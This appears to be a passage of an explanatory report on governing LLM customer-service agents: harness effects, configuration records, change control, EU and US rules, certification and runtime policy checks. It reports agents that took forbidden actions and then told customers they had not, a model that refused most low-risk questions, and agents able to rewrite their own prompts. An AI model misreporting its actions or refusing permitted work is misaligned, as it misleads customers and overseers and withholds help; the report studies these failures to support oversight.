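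- a pipeline, in which the bank's software does all the lookups first and the model returns one list of actions with a message to the customer;
- a tool loop, in which the model calls one tool at a time with the full manual in its prompt;
- the same loop with the manual available only through search;
- the same loop with 80 harmless notes on the customer's history added;
- the same loop with a reviewer, a separate call to the same model that approves or blocks each action and message.

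Each of the 20 pairs of model and harness handled the same 156 cases, which made 3,120 episodes. A program checked the log of executed actions and sent messages for anything forbidden and for any required action that was missing. This is the share of cases with neither fault:

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
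| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All four | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

The averages in the last row differ by at most 4.8 points, but Qwen's scores differ by up to 11.5 points, enough to make it the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst with search. Chance is unlikely to explain Qwen's spread (p < 0.001) or DeepSeek V4 Flash's spread of 8.3 points (p = 0.003), but it could explain Gemma's (p = 0.07). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was practically unaffected. The direct test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, which Huyut rightly calls suggestive.

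The reviewer had the clearest benefit, reducing the share of episodes with a violation from 9.6% with the plain tool loop to 6.4%. Agents missed required actions no more often, but input token use was about 1.8 times as high. The share of correct cases rose from 69% to 88% for disputed payments but stayed at 67% for the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. Huyut suggests that the reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent when counting days. No harness fixed the errors on this rule, although a few lines of date code could check it.

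In 111 of the 624 search episodes, the agent never retrieved a relevant section of the manual. Of those episodes, 17.1% ended in a violation, compared with 10.3% of the others. The long customer history raised the violation rate slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%.

The simulated bank never blocked a forbidden action, so none of the five harnesses had anything like the $100 check in the kitchen shop's refund function, and the experiment can't show how much such a check would add. The experiment also had limited room to detect differences, because accuracy was at least 93% on seven of the eleven groups of rules in every harness except search.

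### Messages that denied the action

In many of the violations, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. For example, a customer asks to withdraw from a loan after the deadline, and the agent processes the withdrawal. When the customer then asks for an exception, the agent replies that the period has expired and it cannot help.

Huyut had two models compare each episode's messages with its executed actions. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes with a violation, both models judged that a message denied an action the agent had taken. The rate was highest in the pipeline, at 41.3%. The model there writes its list of actions before its message, and in several episodes it corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal.

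The customer's scripted second message asked for an exception as though the agent had already refused. That may have prompted some of the denials, so the 26% is approximate. Huyut coded 100 episodes without seeing the judges' labels and mostly agreed with them. Anyone reading only the conversations would have counted the episodes with denials as correct refusals.

### Dividing the variation into parts

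A standard way to compare the model's influence with the harness's is to split the variation in scores into parts. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write the average score of model m in harness h on run s as

y(m,h,s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,s)

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is how far a model's average, taken over all harnesses, lies from μ, and the harness effect β is the same for a harness over all models. The interaction γ is how far a particular pair lies from what α and β together predict. The noise ε is how far one run lies from its pair's average. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the squared effects add up exactly:

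SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(noise)

SS stands for sum of squares, and dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variance.

Huyut did not report how the variation splits between model and harness, but it can be calculated from the 20 rates. The overall average is 89.455%, and the four models' averages differ from it by −1.1, −1.0, −0.3 and +2.5 points, in the order of the table. The squares of the unrounded differences add up to 8.47, and multiplying by the five harnesses gives 42.3 for the model. The five harness averages differ from the overall average by +1.1, −0.7, −2.1, −1.0 and +2.7 points. The squares of these unrounded differences add up to 14.3, and multiplying by the four models gives 57.4 for the harness.

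Qwen with search is an example of how the interaction is calculated. Qwen's average is 0.3 points below the overall average and the search average is 2.1 points below it, so the expected rate for the pair is about 87.0%. The actual rate was 82.1%, which is 4.9 points lower. Squaring the difference between the actual and expected rates in each of the 20 cells and adding the squares gives 72.5.

| Part | Sum of squares | Share |
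|---|---|---|
| Model | 42.3 | 25% |
| Harness | 57.4 | 33% |
| Interaction, including noise | 72.5 | 42% |

The harness accounts for more of the variation in rates than the model does, and the interaction between them accounts for more than either. But the table has only one rate for each model-harness pair, so chance variation can't be separated out, and it inflates all three figures.

We can estimate the size of that inflation. If a pair's true rate is p percent, its measured rate over 156 cases has a variance of p(100 − p)/156, or 6.05 when p is 89.455. The interaction contains (4 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 12 independent differences. Even if no harness suited any model better than another, we would expect chance to produce an interaction of about 12 × 6.05 = 72.6, almost exactly the figure in the table.

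That calculation assumes each cell had its own random set of cases, but all of them used the same 156. A case that is hard for every agent lowers all the rates together and cancels out of the interaction, so chance contributes less than the calculation implies. Huyut's test, which accounts for the shared cases, gave a value of 19.8, where chance alone would give about 12 on average. This suggests that roughly 60% of the interaction term is noise. Half of the term comes from two cells, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both with search. Qwen's trouble with search is probably real, but the 42% is not a reliable measure of how much matching models to harnesses matters.

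### Why 0.5% and 33% do not conflict

Gringras reports that the harness explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The 0.5% appears to be a share of the variance across single answers, while the 33% from the bank is a share of the variance across averages of 156 cases.

A single answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary widely even within one set-up. If 89.455% of episodes are correct, their variance is 89.455 × 10.545, or about 943 squared points. The variance between the harness averages in the bank is only 57.4/20, or 2.87. The harness therefore explains about 0.3% of the variance over single episodes. It explains 33% of the variance over cell averages in the same data, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual cases and keeps the differences between cells.

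The same calculation with Gringras's four overall rates gives 0.44%, close to the reported 0.5%. Changes in opposite directions, such as those of Opus and Llama 4, cancel out in those rates, so the figure leaves out much of how each model changed. The 15.1% for benchmarks mostly reflects how hard the questions were. For example, direct prompting gave 90.8% safe answers on bias and 33.8% on sycophancy. A deployer has usually settled its tasks before it chooses a harness, so comparing 0.5% with 15.1% is of little help in making that choice.

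A factor that explains a tiny share of variance can still matter. Suppose one harness pays 5% of the shop's large refund requests without approval and another pays 10%. The choice of harness would explain only 0.9% of the variance in single outcomes, but with 5,000 such requests a year, the second harness would make 250 more wrong payments. If the shop compared only the two averages, the choice of harness would explain 100% of the variance between them, even if the rates were 5.0% and 5.1%. The difference in failure rates is therefore more useful for deployment decisions than either share.

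### Why the harness's share differs between studies

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five widely used harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, on 107 medical tasks. They ran each task three times with each pairing of model and harness, for a total of 8,025 episodes, which let them estimate noise separately. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance and the harness for 12%.

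Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, found nearly the opposite on coding. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, with two runs of each. Changing the harness shifted the success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model shifted it by 2.5 to 5 points.

The table compares the studies. The shares for Huyut and for Zhang and colleagues come from applying the formula to their published averages, so noise is mixed into the other parts.

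| Study and tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huyut, banking rules | 25% | 33% | 42% | not separate |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separate |
| Wang and colleagues, average of four kinds of medical task | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| The same study, finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| The same study, clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |

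These shares depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a public leaderboard, but built very different harnesses. The simplest had no retries or output checks, while the fullest checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Comparing similar models in such different harnesses will almost automatically give the harness a large share. The researchers limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable ability. They also found that two models swapped rank when the harness changed in six of nine comparisons, but with 100 tasks and gaps of a few points, chance could have produced many of those reversals.

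The medical study compared models of more varied ability, so the choice of model explains a larger share of the variation in its results. When its researchers looked at only three of the models, on the long patient histories, the harness explained more of the variation than the model did. The study therefore limits how far the coding finding extends, but it does not refute the narrower thesis.

In the medical study, the harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer at all on clinical calculations and patient histories. The share of episodes with an answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. In eight of ten comparisons, average scores on the questions that every harness had answered differed by only 2 to 6 points. ZeroClaw, one of the harnesses, has an optional check that reminds the model when its answer file is missing. Turning it on raised one model's score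 on the patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51. Such a gain may come from more reliable delivery of answers, with no change in medical judgement.

Wang and colleagues built a harness with parts they could switch off, so that they could test each mechanism separately. Without compaction, which summarises older text, Qwen3.6's score on long browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the history outgrew the available space in 67 of 72 episodes. Compaction can lose a deployer's rules, but these agents could not finish long tasks without it. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.18 points lower on the browser tasks when the planning tool was removed, while Qwen3.6's average did not change.

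Some comparisons find little or no effect. Huyut cites SABER, a benchmark of coding agents by Hu and colleagues (2026), on which three agent frameworks had nearly identical rates of harmful violations. Wang and colleagues cite work by Vats and Golev (2026) in which harnesses for coding in a terminal differed greatly in cost but little in accuracy. But they also cite Starace (2026), who found accuracy gaps of up to 28 points on a test of general assistants. The results may be mixed because some harnesses differ in features that a given task doesn't use. For example, a harness's method of compaction can't matter in conversations too short to need it.

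Two harnesses with the same average score can also behave differently on particular requests. In Gringras's control test of plain factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the individual answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A deployer that changed harnesses because the averages were equal could still find that different customers got the wrong answer.

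### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long agent tasks can't be used to compare models unless the harness is known. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In the standard harness, the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart. A company that compared one model's score in Claude Code with another's in the standard harness could credit the first model with a gain that came from the harness.

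They propose a "harness card" to accompany each score. It would cover seven things:

- execution, including sandboxing and limits on steps;
- the tools, with their definitions and error messages;
- context, including compaction, retrieval and memory;
- scheduling, meaning the agent's loop and its rules for retrying or escalating;
- the logs it keeps;
- checks on outputs;
- permissions and points where a person must approve.

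Zhang and colleagues accept that running every model in the same harness is a valid way to rank them, but the ranking would hold only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. They respond to the objection that better models will make harnesses matter less by arguing that developers have continued to redesign harnesses as models improved, and that a model can recover from a failed tool call only if the harness reports the failure. This is a reason to expect harnesses to keep mattering, but it doesn't establish that their effects will stay as large.

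A third objection is that separating a model from its harness is artificial, because nobody deploys one without the other. Zhang and colleagues agree that a deployer should judge the whole agent, and they want the separation only for claims about models. The kitchen shop needs to know how its own model and harness behave together, and it can learn from a published card, at most, how closely someone else's test resembled its system.

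Their minimum design for separating the two influences is to test two models in two harnesses on the same tasks. The shop could run all four combinations on its 200 simulated refund requests. If each combination handled about 90% correctly, and the shop treated each set of requests as a separate sample, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points between two combinations could easily be due to chance. Because every combination would get the same requests, the shop could also compare the outcomes request by request and detect somewhat smaller differences.

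## Recording, disclosing and approving a configuration

A shop's test results apply only to the configuration it tested. If someone later edits the returns manual the system uses, or the provider replaces the model, the shop is running an untested system and may not know it. The shop needs a record of the configuration it approved, a way to detect changes to it, and a person with the authority to accept or refuse them.

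### What goes in the record

Claude Code's faults in the spring of 2026 show why the record needs dates. On April 5, April 9 and April 18, users might have made similar complaints about sessions left idle for more than an hour, but a different combination of faults was active on each date. To find the cause, engineers would need to know which settings applied on each date.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides a system like this into eight layers, from source data to the new data that an action produces. The shop can write down the settings for some layers in advance, such as retrieval, memory and tools. Decisions and actions happen only when a customer makes a request, so the shop should log them. The book calls for an auditable chain from the source data to the effect of each action. The shop can link its log to the recorded settings by stamping every logged conversation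 with the identifier of the configuration that handled it.

A short record for the refund assistant might look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Entry | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers order questions and handles refunds | Manager rereads it at each approval |
| Model | The provider's dated version, not its "latest" label; decoding settings | Version name returned with each response; 30 fixed requests every night |
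| Prompt layers | Provider's layer: not visible. Shop's prompt: version 14. Text the harness adds: version 6 | Hash of the fixed text as sent to the model |
| Retrieval | Returns manual of November 24, cut into 212 passages; best three per question; search software version | Hash of the passages and settings |
| Tools | Definitions of the order lookup, refund and supervisor tools; refund code 2.3 | Hash of definitions and code; nightly probes of the lookup |
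| Permissions | Lookup can only read; refund code rejects more than $100 without approval | Attempts to break each limit in a test account |
| Memory | Keeps contact preferences and past refunds, never approvals; deletes notes after 12 months | Hash of the rules; log of every note that enters a context |
| Compaction | None; the harness ends a chat after 40 turns | Hash of the setting |
| Harness | Build 381, with exact versions of all its software libraries | Hash of the build |
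| Approval | Passed 200 simulated requests above $100 on December 1; approved by the operations manager; replaces the configuration of November 12 | Signed entry |

The record should show where it is incomplete. The shop can't see any instructions the provider adds above the shop's own prompt, so it marks that layer as not visible instead of leaving it out. An auditor then knows that the provider may have added to the context.

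### What a hash detects and what it misses

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing $100 to $150 in the shop's prompt gives a completely different one. The shop can hash each part and then hash the results together:

C = h( h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ )

Here h is the hash function, h₁ to hₙ are the codes of the separate parts, and ‖ means joining them end to end. If the current C matches the approved one, none of the hashed parts has changed. If it doesn't, comparing the separate codes shows which parts changed.

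The shop should hash the fixed text of the prompt just before the harness sends it to the model. In July 2025, a code update added old instructions to Grok's prompt, and a hash of the file that xAI's staff edited would not have shown the change.

The shop can hash only what it can read, which includes the definition that a supplier's server publishes for a tool but not the program that runs on that server. A hash would therefore not have detected the drift in the AWS documentation tool, though probes like ProbeID's can detect some changes of this kind.

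Memory is supposed to change, so it is more useful to hash the rules for writing and deleting notes, and to log the notes that enter each context, than to hash the stored notes themselves. Hashing the notes would set off an alarm after almost every conversation, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

The shop can't hash a rented model either, because the provider holds the weights. A dated version name is only the provider's assurance that the model hasn't changed. The 30 nightly requests provide only weak independent evidence. If an unannounced update altered the response to one request in a hundred, a night's run would miss it about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). A deployer that runs an open-weight model can hash the weights file.

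An agent can also change its own configuration after approval. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent able to run code may rewrite its own prompts or create lasting tools while it works, but that most agents in companies cannot yet do this. For those that can, the deployer would have to compare hashes while the agent runs as well as at release.

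### Deciding which changes need a new test

A corrected comma and a doubled refund limit both produce a new hash. Somebody has to decide how much testing each one needs, and it is easier to decide this before anyone is in a hurry. The shop might adopt these rules:

| Change | Test before release | Who approves | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or tone in the prompt | 50 ordinary requests and 50 above the limit | Lead developer | Restore the old prompt |
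| Refund limit | Requests just below, at and above the new limit | Finance manager | Restore prompt, manual and code together |
| New model version | Full test set, with the shop's own prompt, manual and tools | Operations manager | Return to the old version while the provider still offers it |
| New tool, or wider permission for an old one | Full test set, plus attempts to misuse the tool | Operations manager and a security reviewer | Withdraw the tool and its credential |
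| Rules for memory | Tests that span several conversations | Operations manager | Restore the rules and remove notes written under the new ones |
| New purpose, such as deciding who gets credit | New assessment from the beginning | The owner | Stop that use |

Even the greeting needs a few tests, as Anthropic found with its line about shorter replies.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a worked-out version of this idea for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers want to keep improving such devices, and a new application for each improvement would be slow. In 2019 the agency proposed letting them describe future changes in the original application. If the FDA accepts this predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control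 Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how it will develop, test and release them;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and the manufacturer should link each planned change to the methods that apply to it. In August 2025 the FDA issued the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the manufacturer has to define its acceptance criteria in advance. This stops it from deciding, after seeing a disappointing result, that the result is good enough. According to Brown and Szewczyk's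 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a change that falls outside the plan or departs from its methods needs a new submission. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The shop could write such a plan on one page. The change might be a newer version of the same model. Under the protocol, the shop would test the new version on 200 requests above the limit and 300 ordinary ones. It would accept the version only if every request above the limit went to a supervisor and at least 290 ordinary ones ended in the right refund. It would then send 5% of its chats to the new version for a week. In the impact assessment, the shop would note that the refund code still caps any single unapproved payment at $100.

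The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer decides when a change happens. This fits the shop less well, because a provider can update a rented model before the shop has run any tests. A contract that requires notice of updates, or a dated model version that the provider promises to keep available for some months, would give the shop time to use its plan.

Rolling back is also harder than it looks from the last column of the table. Restoring the old prompt does not recover money that the assistant paid out under the new one. Notes that the assistant wrote under the faulty configuration stay in memory and can affect the restored one. Tools add another risk, as with the GitHub tool whose older version created public repositories by default. If the shop restores a tool's code, it has to restore the matching definition at the same time. It is therefore safest to roll back the whole recorded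 configuration and separately check whatever the system wrote or did in the meantime.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a useful division of labour for approving changes. It analyses four responsibilities that the EU's code for general-purpose AI asks large model providers to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also covers the duty to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A small organisation can't fill four departments, but it can require approval from someone other than the person who wants the change. It also has to make approval hard to skip, since someone bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025.

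### When a change has legal consequences in the EU

The EU's AI Act attaches legal consequences to some changes. A high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must undergo a conformity assessment before release. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change may legally become the system's provider and take on a provider's duties.

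Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tests this definition on a retailer that buys software to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. These smaller changes are harder to classify:

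- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the software on the past year's applications.
- It lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

The answer depends heavily on what the first assessment covered. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define its scope. A broad assessment saves work later but may provide little evidence about any particular change.

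A change that is harmless in one system can still cause problems in a larger system that includes it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery, and the scores feed into programs for anaesthesia and for monitoring patients on the ward. The first vendor improves its estimates for elderly patients under a change plan it declared in advance. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two programs may be working with inputs outside the range their makers tested. The risk to patients may have changed even if no single system has undergone a substantial modification. A change plan should therefore list everything that uses the changed part's output.

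Under the EU AI Act, a company that writes a prompt template instructing a general-purpose assistant to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model. This is the reason for the first row of the shop's record. Schnurr finds the Act less clear about an agent that starts doing a high-risk task on its own, since nobody chose the new purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would classify a combination of parts, including linked agents, as one system, so that a provider can't escape the rules by splitting it up.

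The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* points out that the regulation does not define "substantial". Companies therefore have a reason to keep good records of old systems, but also to put off improving them. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification.

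The Act does not list refunds as a high-risk use, so the kitchen shop would keep its record and change plan for its own benefit.

### What governments ask about prompts

Few official documents mention system prompts. *Prompt Governance?* reports a search of several jurisdictions that found eight relevant documents. The most explicit are a US procurement policy and an EU code.

The US policy began with Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral, which includes not favouring what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI". A vendor may show neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, or with specifications, evaluations or other documents.

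In December 2025, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies. At a minimum, agencies must obtain summary documents about the model, the system or its data. These documents usually leave out the prompt. Agencies may then ask for more information about training, evaluations, controls that a business customer adds, and modifications by third parties. The memorandum mentions system prompts under all of these headings except evaluations. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum and read a prompt that calls for neutrality without ever asking whether the model's answers are neutral.

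The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps providers meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, providers of the most advanced models should write a specification containing the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt, and give it to evaluation teams. This is better than the US approach because the people who read the prompt also test the model. But the code has no provision for version numbers, a change log or a new evaluation after the prompt changes, or for the layers of instructions that other companies add.

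Smaller projects fill some of these gaps. Singapore's draft kit for testing applications proposes measuring how prompts affect data leaks and excessive filtering. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in a trial of models that evaluate procurement applications, puts prompts under change control along with models and data sets.

### What a disclosed prompt is evidence of

*Prompt Governance?* criticises the main US and EU instruments for treating a prompt's wording as a guide to what the system does. The paper warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a vendor supplies a carefully written prompt and satisfies the regulator, but the system behaves as before. This worry is realistic, since the generic safety prompt that Mohan and colleagues tested, for example, made almost no difference. Another worry is that officials will keep adding instructions because prompts are so easy to edit,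 whether or not those instructions can achieve their purpose. The paper also notes that governments could use their buying power to make vendors weaken safety instructions.

The paper treats disclosed text as a useful starting point, to be combined with evidence of behaviour and a history of changes. Disclosure is better at exposing bad intentions than at confirming good behaviour. An instruction to promote a political claim, like the one in Grok's prompt in May 2025, is strong evidence against the company, while an instruction to be neutral is only weak evidence in its favour. Disclosure also gives evaluators a stated aim to test against.

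Companies say they keep prompts secret because a prompt may contain commercially valuable work, help attackers get around its rules, or describe user roles and internal operations. But secrecy offers limited protection, since outsiders can often extract hidden prompts, and some companies now publish theirs. The case for secrecy is stronger for particular details. If the shop's prompt says that a fourth refund claim in 90 days triggers a fraud check, publishing it would help fraudsters avoid the check by stopping at three. The shop could move that rule into code, or show the full prompt only to an auditor.

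A hash offers a partial compromise. The shop could publish the prompt's hash on the day the prompt goes live and later show the text to an auditor, who could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the text since. For a short prompt, the shop should add a long random string before hashing, or outsiders could test guesses until one matched. The hash would show that the text existed on that date, but the auditor would still need logs to establish that the assistant had used it.

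### Certifying two systems built on different models

A regulator may have to judge two suppliers that offer the same public service on different models. Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence would justify certifying both in *The Harness Is the Contract*. They assembled 146 questions about South Australian services, on subjects such as court procedure, bushfires and the protection of vulnerable adults. A correct system would refuse 16 of them. They tested ten models on every question, running each model on its own, with each of two kinds of retrieval, and inside a harness.

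The harness has three parts. The first adds rules to the prompt based on the question's subject and risk. The second limits retrieval to a register of 951 government sources. The third requires the model to record on a fixed form whether it is refusing, whether the case should go to someone else and whether a person should review it.

When the models worked alone, the most cautious refused 97.3% of the questions and the least cautious 1.4%, a gap of 95.9 percentage points. The two kinds of retrieval reduced the gap to 37.7 and 34.9 points, and the harness reduced it to 21.9. The following counts for six of the models come from working backwards from the published refusal rates and accuracy scores:

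| Model | Refusals alone (correct ones) | Refusals in the harness (correct ones) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 142 (16) | 24 (16) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 (13) | 42 (13) |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 (0) | 30 (15) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 (0) | 10 (7) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39 (10) | 14 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 (6) | 23 (14) |

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that a regulator should certify the harness and treat the model as a replaceable component. Their results support only part of this, because the harness made the models behave much more alike but did not make them interchangeable. In the same harness, Opus refused all 16 questions it should have refused, while GPT-5.4-mini answered nine of them. The share of the 37 high-risk questions marked for human review ranged from 78% to 100% across models.

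The harness also used information that a deployed system would not have. For 43 questions, some of its added rules came from the benchmark's labels. In one mode, the harness added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests on exactly the questions where refusal was correct. Retrieval also favoured the sources the benchmark listed as correct. The researchers disclose this and repeated part of the analysis on the other 103 questions. On those, the gap in refusal rates was still only 18.5 points, but the models agreed slightly less about which questions to refuse than they did without the harness. The correct refusals in the table can't be checked this way, because all 16 questions were among the 43.

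The fall in needless refusals is more convincing. Opus refused 52 of 56 low-risk questions on its own and none in the harness. None of these questions had such labels. One of the harness's standing rules was to prefer a limited answer to a refusal, which may explain much of the change.

In a small test with false statements planted in government documents, two models using the harness repeated the false statement in 2 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 under each kind of retrieval. The researchers then added a checklist of warning signs to the harness, and neither model repeated a false statement. Twelve cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the test shows the practical appeal of the approach, since one edit changed the rules for both models and the regulator could read it.

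Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend that, for certification, a regulator obtain the harness's rules, source register and response form, keep versions of them, and rerun the same tests each time a supplier changes the model. This is sensible, provided the certificate names the model as well as the harness. The tests would also need more questions. A system that correctly refuses all 16 questions could have a true failure rate as high as 17%, because at that rate it would still pass about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶). To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the system would have to correctly refuse about 300 such questions in a row.

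The study used single questions and did not measure what happens when sources go out of date or a supplier replaces a model, so its results don't show how long a certificate should last. One option is to tie the certificate to the recorded configuration and an agreed change plan, and to suspend it when the supplier makes a change outside the plan.

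## Enforcing rules while the system runs

A configuration record can show which rules applied when the shop's assistant paid a refund, but it can't stop the payment. To stop one, the shop needs a runtime policy, a rule that code outside the model evaluates before a proposed action goes ahead.

### Telling the model and checking the call

Telling a model the rules makes it break them far less often. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) put Claude Sonnet 5 through episodes designed to provoke forbidden tool calls. Without the policy in its prompt, the model had no way to know the rules and made such calls in over 98% of episodes. With the policy, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%. A second model, trained to judge each proposed call, brought it down to about 8%.

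A check in ordinary code involves no second model. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote several such checks for an airline's customer service agent. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, whose cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation even when the airline's written policy forbids it. When the agent proposes a call, the harness first runs a short function:

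check( tool, inputs, database ) → allow or reject

If the function rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the model receives the reason instead of a result. The model can then try something else.

In one task, a customer gives false details to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The check read the booking record, so the false details had no effect on it. Without checks, such mistakes are hard to notice. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

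### Access control and the path

Access control, the simplest check of this kind, gives each agent a list of things it may do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend refusing every tool call that no rule expressly allows. They also recommend that searches return only records the user could open directly, so the model never receives the rest. In the shop, the order lookup would return only the signed-in customer's orders.

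A list of permissions ignores what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may both read a company database and send email. Either action may be harmless alone, but an email to an outsider just after the agent has read confidential records could leak them. Their framework, published in March 2026, therefore treats a policy as a function of four things:

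p = π( A, P, s, Σ )

A is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner. P is the path of steps the agent has completed in the current task, and s is the proposed action with its inputs. Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data. The result, p, is the probability that the action would break the policy.

Access control is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. The shop's $100 check also uses the amount, but not the path.

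One of the paper's example policies scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If labels run from 0 to 5 and the most sensitive file the agent has read is labelled 4, the message scores 4/5, or 0.8. It scores 0 if the agent has read only public data. A policy engine then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses it to ask a person or give the model a hint. Identical inputs produce the same score, so an auditor can recompute it later.

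Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company whose policy engine is the paper's example implementation. The paper offers a useful way to describe policies, but it reports no experiment and gives no evidence of how well they work.

### Combining several policies

An action may fall under several policies at once. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores like this:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

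Suppose one policy assigns a refund a 0.2 chance of breaking the fraud rules, and another assigns it a 0.5 chance of breaking the rules on damaged goods. The combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6.

The paper presents v as the chance that the action breaks at least one policy, which is correct only if the violations are independent. The true chance is 0.5 if every refund that breaks the fraud rules also breaks the other rules, and 0.7 if no refund breaks both.

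The error can grow as the shop adds policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, but if they all react to the same suspicious feature, the true chance of a violation could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores could together block an action that no single policy would block. They also say that Kyvvu's current scores indicate how serious a concern is and that nobody has calibrated them against actual violations, so a score of 0.6 can't yet be read as a probability.

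*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that avoids the arithmetic. Two of the paper's three authors work at eBay. In AgentBound, three separate authorities each return permit, review or deny, and the framework applies the strictest answer. Twenty mild concerns that each result in "permit" therefore still result in "permit", even if they should be worrying in combination. For rules with a yes-or-no answer, the two methods agree, since a single score of 1 makes v equal to 1. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be of this kind, so the shop can probably avoid the formula.

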